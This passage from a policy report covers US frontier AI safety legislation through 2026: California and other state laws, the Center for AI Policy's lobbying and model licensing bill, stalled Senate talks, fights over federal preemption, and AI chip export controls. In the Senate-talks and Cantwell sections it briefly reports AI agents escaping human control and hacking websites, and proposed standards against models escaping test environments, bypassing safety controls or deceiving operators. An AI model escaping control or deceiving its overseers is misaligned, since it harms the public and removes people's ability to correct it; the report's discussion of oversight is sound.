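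The objection applies most strongly to the frameworks. Even so, a company that publishes a promise to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, then skips a test, now risks a fine in California. It can still weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The law makes it harder to abandon a safety commitment quietly, but a company willing to accept criticism can still abandon one.

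The objection is weaker against the requirement to report to the state. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety plan can still keep an accident secret, or say nothing about a dangerous model that it uses only internally. Under the new laws, the state should learn about at least some of these cases, although the narrow definition of an incident will exclude others.

The government capacity Revanur hopes these laws will build is still modest. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out an earlier version of SB 53, and said it could not do the work without additional funding.

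## Lobbying Congress for federal safety rules

Advocates have won frontier AI laws in three states but none in Congress. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025, left a detailed public account of how lobbying works and how slowly it produces results.

### What the lobbyists did

CAIP's lobbyists met congressional staff for half an hour at a time. The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that they saw most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. The lobbyists explained the catastrophic risks of AI and offered to introduce staff to technical experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents. Many staff had never heard that AI could endanger the public on that scale.

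CAIP held 406 meetings in just under two years, or about 200 a year. By 2025 it had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Visiting every member's office each quarter would have taken 2,140 meetings a year, roughly ten times what CAIP managed, so a group of this size has to concentrate on party leaders and the committees that handle AI.

CAIP held happy hours to meet new congressional staff, as well as briefings on subjects they already followed, such as AI in music, education or national security. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Testimony at hearings is harder to arrange because committees choose the witnesses. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who leads lobbying for another group, the AI Policy Network,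 has testified about superintelligence before the House committee on China.

Congressional staff often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, since few offices want to back a bill that cannot pass. CAIP therefore employed one person to talk to industry, open-source developers and copyright holders, and another to organize volunteers. Earlier, when it tried to do without these roles, offices asked whom it represented and it had no good answer.

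Lobbyists also work on the wording of bills. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. CAIP also submitted 15 proposals for the annual defense and spending bills. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe argued that when no advocate endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts do not consider the risk important.

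None of the three edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He kept the offices' names confidential, as is normal in Washington, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

### A model bill with permits and emergency powers

CAIP's most ambitious product was a complete federal bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which it published in April 2024. The bill would have created an agency to license advanced AI, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in thezvi's *RTFB*. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers:

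| Tier | Systems covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10²⁴ operations or more that fit no higher tier | Register a training plan, test every month, and stop training if the system scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or near the frontier | Get separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment |
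| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

CAIP's 10²⁴ threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the computation set by CAIP's threshold, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

Three randomly chosen judges would decide each permit application within 60 days. They would score the developer's plans for predicting what the system could do, preventing its escape during training and shutting it down if necessary. They could also consider the developer's reputation and require audits or insurance. A developer could appeal within the agency and then go to court. Anyone who knowingly trained a system after the agency refused a permit, or who defied an emergency order, could face 10 to 25 years in prison.

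Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims but worried about the scoring. A company might spend heavily on a system without knowing what score the system would need for release, and officials could use their discretion to favor established firms.

Free-market critics objected to the whole approach. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint." Neil Chilson warned in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency's head could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without the president's approval. He also pointed out that buying or selling a single covered chip without filing the right form would be a crime.

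Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the agency's emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. This is a real limit on the agency, but the president could then keep an emergency in force for up to a year without asking Congress. Green-Lowe also said that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models, which Chilson had listed among its targets. Mowshowitz read the bill as letting such systems use an application form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption.

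Green-Lowe's reply on open-source AI was weaker. Chilson had said that open-source projects would have to identify and track their users. Green-Lowe answered that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But Mowshowitz found that a high-concern model with downloadable weights would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment, because its developer could not trace, monitor or shut down the copies. Mowshowitz thought this was the right result, though to an open-source developer it would look much like a ban.

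The best argument for the emergency powers is that a government without clear authority may do too little or too much. The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, were a later example. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in July 2026 that the government had apparently been caught by surprise and had used powers never designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company. This is a good reason to write emergency rules in advance, but they could be much narrower than CAIP's.

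### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP revised the bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans. The new version (Center for AI Policy, 2025) relied on private auditors instead of a large licensing agency. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's deployment if it was not satisfied. People harmed by an AI disaster could sue if they had together suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

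By then CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks. It needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, a fifteenth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024. Green-Lowe said that several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call in 2024, but that in 2025 many of the funders he had expected to support CAIP gave it nothing. Some told him that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, and others said they had heard unfavorable opinions of CAIP. He said none of them gave specific criticisms.

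Former staff later acknowledged that the group had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members had also left over disagreements about direction. The former staff still thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy. Funders had some reason to be cautious, because failed advocacy can entrench a bad law or turn AI safety into a partisan issue, while a failed research project usually just wastes money.

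CAIP's decision to focus on Congress is also open to question. Green-Lowe chose this strategy because Congress can override state laws and rarely repeals its own. By the summer of 2026, advocates working at the state level had secured three laws, although Congress could still override them.

Green-Lowe did not expect quick results. He thought Congress would act after a disaster or a frightening near miss, and that advocates needed a finished bill and trusted contacts before then. In his view, they had wasted their chance in spring 2023, when legislators were alarmed about AI but the movement had no such bill or contacts. The next chance came in September 2026, after CAIP had closed.

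### Narrower federal bills

Other advocates supported more modest bills. One Senate bill, by Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft, would do the same and have CAISI evaluate both American and foreign systems, according to ArcaMax. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and a future administration could change it again as long as no statute defines its work. Testing under voluntary standards could reveal a danger, but CAISI could not stop a company from releasing the model.

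Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further with S. 2938, a bill that would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. The bill dates from the end of September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025). A year later, the senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

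Whistleblower protection has drawn less opposition. In May 2025 Green-Lowe expected a bill covering AI developers' employees within weeks and thought it could win bipartisan support. The Great American AI Act would also forbid frontier developers to retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Cato Institute approved of the act's protections because they were narrower than those in state proposals. It worried that disgruntled employees could make accusations under a broader law to avoid being laid off. But narrow protections may leave out people with important information, such as the contractors whom California's SB 53 does not cover.

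### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

In early September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Over the summer, groups of AI agents had escaped human control and hacked into public websites.

Three senators were already working on a bill: Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that insiders considered it the only safety bill with a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished draft. Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a narrower subject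 than the advocates' concerns about losing control of AI.

Other legislators wanted stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In 2025, Green-Lowe had found that raising such a ban with congressional staff produced "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting. Representative Ro Khanna called, much as CAIP's bill did, for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, although two years earlier he had signed a letter opposing the milder SB 1047. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had no part in the talks, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that she had publicly raised concerns about them.

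Details of the draft came out on September 14 and 15. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The duty resembled the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047, which California's later law left out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. On the duty of care and the power to block models, the Republican-led bill was stronger than any of the state laws it might replace.

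On September 16, twenty organizations sent the Senate a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories included the main safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They demanded binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules.

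The reported draft conflicted with the groups' demand on state laws. It also fell short of their demand for government standards, because under a duty of care a developer chooses its own precautions and the government judges afterward whether they were reasonable. The groups were therefore asking for major changes to the bill most likely to pass, which risked leaving them with no federal law. But a weak federal law that also canceled the state laws could have left them worse off than before.

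*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the day of the letter that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and that President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

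By September 29 the talks had stalled. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed, and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

The negotiators apparently came close to a deal in October, before disagreements with Anthropic, which supports regulation, put it on hold. *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, says that Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks. The company also reportedly objected to one of the bill's strongest provisions, which would give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. This is consistent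 with its position on SB 1047 in 2024, when it asked for transparency and opposed enforcement before any harm occurred.

Green-Lowe was right that frightening events would make Congress take up AI safety. But having a draft ready was not enough in 2026, because senators, companies and advocates still disagreed about what the draft should contain. Solender notes that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed legislators but did far less damage than those events.

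### Cantwell's framework

On October 7 Cantwell published her own plan, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The standards would address loss of control and agents escaping secure test environments. They would also require closer oversight of systems with dangerous capabilities and systems that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

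Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that the government should test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, because that work may require national security expertise, and that outside testers could check whether a model deceives its operators. Developers would have to publish risks and report serious incidents, including any in which an AI system dangerously improves itself without human instruction.

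The plan would give the coalition its first two demands, government standards and mandatory audits. It goes well beyond the voluntary standards in the bill Cantwell co-sponsored with Young earlier in the year. But it has only six broad points and no legislative text, and it leaves enforcement undecided, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. The bill Cantwell writes will determine whether the government could stop a release, the most contested question in the Senate talks.

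Cato's response was less hostile than its reaction to CAIP's bill. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) accepted that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules would be costly and confusing. The cost is probably modest for frontier models so far, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar, but it would grow if many more states passed laws that differed from these.

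### Whether voluntary agreements are enough

The White House and some Republicans in Congress prefer voluntary standards, arguing that companies already cooperate and that binding rules could slow American firms down. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that frontier developers have adopted voluntary commitments with the White House and work with CAISI to evaluate models before release. Companies and testers can also revise a voluntary agreement much faster than Congress can amend a law, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

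OpenAI does not consider this enough and wants federal law to build on it. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged Congress in September to show "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection."

Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that voluntary standards fail if even one leading company refuses to join or breaks its promise under competitive pressure. He said that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, then broke that promise without any financial penalty. Outside evaluators have little bargaining power when a company can decline to be tested. Many evaluators had to work quickly, on preliminary versions of a model that lacked some of the final version's abilities.

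The Americans for Responsible Innovation letter called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but one limited to what the companies allowed. The groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. This incomplete disclosure is the hardest problem for a voluntary system and a strong reason to require incident reports by law.

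### What the next Congress inherits

None of the main federal proposals had become law by the November election. The table shows how far each had advanced.

| Proposal | Who would be covered | What the government could block | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP's 2025 model bill | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems | Deployment after an inadequate audit | CAIP closed in 2025 |
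| Young and Cantwell's S. 3952 | No one is bound; testing standards are voluntary | Nothing | Introduced in 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | AI systems in a federal assessment program | Not settled in the public debate | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | AI developers, under a duty of care | Unsafe models | On hold in late October 2026 |
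| Cantwell's framework | Frontier developers | Undecided | Principles published in October 2026 |

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee and turn her framework into a bill.

In the House, Representative Ted Lieu had already privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have a bill that would require a "kill switch" that a person can use to turn off an AI system. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have a broader proposal, the Frontier Act. A select committee could bring such proposals together, although House select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while standing committees write the bills.

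Supporters will still need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, President Trump's signature. That gives them good reason to keep negotiating with Cruz and Thune, even though the coalition rejected a central part of the senators' draft.

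## Opposing federal preemption of state AI laws

The safety groups had been fighting federal preemption for more than a year before they wrote to the Senate in September 2026. Congress has not passed any version of it, although its sponsors now offer much more in return than they did at first. President Trump has tried to achieve part of it without Congress.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

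Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. When Congress regulates a subject, it can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can prohibit stricter state rules. A moratorium blocks state laws for a fixed period without necessarily replacing them with federal rules.

Incident reporting shows the difference. Suppose Congress chose a deadline of seven days, between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours:

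| | California | New York | A state with no AI safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law alone | 15 days | 72 hours | No duty |
| Federal floor of seven days | 7 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Federal ceiling of seven days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium without federal rules | No duty | No duty | No duty |

In this example, even a ceiling would shorten California's deadline and create a duty in the 47 states without such a law. But New York would lose its faster deadline, and no state could tighten the rules after a bad incident. Whether a ceiling makes people safer therefore depends on how strict the federal rule is and how often Congress updates it.

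### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's budget package. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House text exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy, and it contained no federal safety rules. The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

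A plain ban on state AI laws would have almost no effect on the budget, which made it hard to include in a reconciliation bill under Senate rules. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore proposed that states that regulated AI would lose access to a $42.45 billion federal program for building broadband networks. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the budget rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the condition to a new $500 million fund instead. Opponents argued that the wording still put all the broadband money at risk.

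Cruz also needed Republican votes. On June 29 he agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided that those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone the exemption, because a law written to restrain AI places some burden on it, and companies could have asked a court to find that burden undue.

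Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The vote margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. All 47 Democrats opposed it, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. After Blackburn withdrew her support, senators had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to strike it.

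Opponents had spent six weeks making the vote harder for Republicans, and they used the same methods when the idea returned in the autumn:

| Date in 2025 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Wrote to Congress against the House text |
| May 19 | More than 100 organizations | Wrote to House leaders |
| June 3 | 260 state legislators from all 50 states | Wrote to Congress |
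| June 27 | 17 Republican governors | Wrote to Senate leaders |
| November 25 | 36 state attorneys general | Wrote to Congress against a second attempt |

The House Judiciary Committee included the governors' letter in its record of a hearing that September. The state officials probably had more influence than the safety groups, because Republican senators could not easily dismiss Republican governors defending their own states' powers.

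### From the defense bill to an executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump called publicly for a single federal standard, and a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked to the press. A letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published on November 26 opposed both the moratorium and the order. It cited Utah's update to its AI law that year, which dealt with mental health chatbots, as evidence that states can adapt quickly. Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill in early December.

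Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, and it cannot repeal a state law. The order's main instructions all depend on somebody else to change what states may do:

| Instruction | What still has to happen |
|---|---|
| The attorney general forms a task force to sue states over their AI laws | A court has to find that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law |
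| States with "onerous" AI laws lose certain broadband money | A state has to decide that the money is worth more than the law, and it can challenge the condition in court |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains how federal consumer law overrides some state AI laws | A court has to agree |
| White House officials recommend a federal law that preempts state laws | Congress has to pass it |

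Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) said these recommendations did not change the law and advised companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal requirements. In July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act was "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

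The administration could still put pressure on states without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill and considered it beyond repair. The bill failed. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act with a milder law in May, before any judge ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, since the legislature had already delayed the act after businesses objected.

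### What the Great American AI Act offered

The 2025 moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without giving safety advocates anything in return. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, create federal duties for the largest developers.

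These developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year, up from the current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules.

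The audits were the best part of the offer. Under the federal draft, auditors would also judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough, which auditors in Illinois do not do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI adds that Illinois lets companies pay auditors of their choice and gives no agency clear authority to write detailed rules for auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. Under the federal draft, CAISI could prevent this by setting minimum standards and revoking licenses. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California cannot do this, and Bullock says xAI complies there with a cursory document.

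The draft had weaknesses even as a federal law. A company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to follow the auditor's advice. The whistleblower section covered only reports of violations of federal law, so it would not have protected an employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal project.

In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could not have required companies to test models before release but could still have regulated how people used AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt one California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft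 itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Bullock thinks the clause would have reached much further than that list. Courts often look at what a state law does instead of what it says. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on the sale of meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a state required chatbot operators to protect children and they could comply only by training the model differently, a court could treat the law as a rule about development. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have overridden child safety laws such as Idaho's.

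### How the safety groups responded

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed the draft before it came out. That week it began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation." ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

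Other people who worry about the same risks wanted to accept the trade. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anton Leicht, the critic of popular AI movements, argues that the federal government urgently needs to build the capacity to regulate AI. In his view, waiting for a Democratic Congress to write a better bill would take time the country may not have. Bullock took a middle position. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

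Their disagreement is largely about which legislature will act next. Anyone who expects the states to keep moving faster than Congress has reason to be reluctant to stop them, even for three years. Those years, roughly 2027 to 2029, may also be when the dangers become clearest and stricter state laws become possible. But states cannot easily do some of the work that advanced AI may require, such as testing a model against classified information about weapons. Someone who thinks that work is urgent could reasonably accept losing a few state laws to get it started.

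The bill also faced opposition outside the safety movement from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, according to Transformer, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow.

### The case for one national standard

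A company normally trains one model for every state and cannot cheaply train a different version for each. Supporters of preemption argue that the strictest large state therefore ends up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. A House subcommittee raised this complaint in the title of a September 2025 hearing, asking whether the country wanted a nationwide strategy or "Californication." In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), a scholar at the free-market R Street Institute urged Congress to act promptly. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the Great American AI Act, warned that 50 different state laws would make the United States fall behind China, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

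State AI laws may burden small companies the most. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, argued in a coalition letter that these laws are often broad, vague and inconsistent. A startup may not be able to absorb legal costs that a large company can, so the laws could protect the biggest firms from competition. The coalition asked only for temporary preemption. California's training data law is a good example of the burden on small companies because it has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers have to publish summaries of their training data just as OpenAI does.

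The argument is much weaker for the frontier safety laws. Their main duties don't apply to small companies, and a large company can usually comply in all three states by following the strictest rule, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. If states later passed contradictory laws, Congress could override those laws and leave the others in place. Bullock recommends preempting state laws in this way, one issue at a time.

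The constitutional version of the argument, that states may not burden interstate commerce, also has limits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress can replace state AI laws with a national standard, but companies cannot count on courts to strike down California's rules just because they affect business elsewhere.

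### A narrower bill, and a proposed floor

Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced their June draft. On July 23 they introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), after what Trahan's office described as seven weeks of work with critics. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors from AI and to regulate companies that use AI models made by others.

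The bill is also stricter than state law in some respects. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order the developer to stop using or releasing it. The first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones could last 90 days at a time.

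These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, considered it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office quoted him in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that left out the bill's opponents.

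ARI still wanted major changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the new bill had dropped the three-year limit, which would make preemption permanent. He also objected that preemption would take effect immediately, although the system of licensed auditors would take years to build. The bill's text supports the complaint about timing, because large developers would have up to a year after it became law to publish a safety framework and hire their first auditor, and in the meantime states might be unable to enforce their own requirements.

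The bill does not define "new," and developers would almost certainly sue over which state laws it blocks. New York could not enforce its 72-hour deadline if "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones, but it could if the word covers only duties that states create after the bill passes. A state law requiring developers to take reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have, might also remain enforceable, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

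According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill, H.R. 9925, has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since the day it was introduced. On November 19, after Democrats won the House, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. This would meet the coalition's demand on state laws and remove ARI's main objection.

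But a floor provides little of the uniformity that industry and many Republicans want from a federal law, and Trahan needs some Republican votes in the Senate. It also leaves courts or an agency to decide which laws are stronger. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stronger than a seven-day one, but it is harder to rank a state law that requires reports within 24 hours and only for incidents in which someone dies.

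## Campaigning for controls on AI chip exports

While the Senate's talks on frontier models stalled, three bills on computer hardware came close to passing. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put them in the annual defense bill. Some AI safety groups lobbied for them alongside national security conservatives, who mainly want the United States to stay ahead of China.

### Why safety groups lobby on hardware

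Anyone can copy a published AI model in minutes, but advanced AI chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a supply chain in which American companies design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms supply the machinery.

Frontier training also needs many chips. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about 71 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for about 100 days. A government can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. Advocates argue that withholding chips slows rivals, which may give leading developers time to be careful. They also argue that a government that knows where the chips are could later check whether other countries were keeping an agreement to limit training.

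Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, since a developer would have to smuggle tens of thousands of chips for one large training run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without importing anything.

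Controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. David Sacks argued as White House AI czar that controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chipmakers, and that the United States has more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. But Beijing protects its chipmakers anyway. In 2025 it told companies not to buy a particular Nvidia chip, and it has reportedly made them buy Chinese chips alongside American ones. China therefore seems likely to develop its own chips whatever Washington allows, though a complete ban would give its chipmakers more customers.

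For now, the chip shortage limits Chinese AI companies. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of limited computing power.

The hardest objection for safety advocates is that controls could sharpen the US-China rivalry and make an agreement less likely. Beijing called the Senate's chip measures a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that thinks the controls are meant to hold it back has less reason to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

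### The administration's decisions on sales to China

Both parties long supported keeping the best chips out of China, but the Trump administration has treated the controls as negotiable. The table draws on Khawam and on Dille (2026), *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Ban sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits |
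| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Announce sales of the much more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, with a 25% tariff for the US Treasury |
| January 2026 | Review H200 and MI325X licenses case by case instead of presuming refusal, and cap shipments of each chip at half its US sales |
| November 2026 | Issue an interim rule to close a loophole in the controls |

The January cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Those chips would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs like the one in the example.

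Exporters also have to certify that their Chinese buyers screen customers to keep out the military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded that this would be hard to verify because chips can change hands once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued for banning all AI chip exports to China.

### What the bills would do

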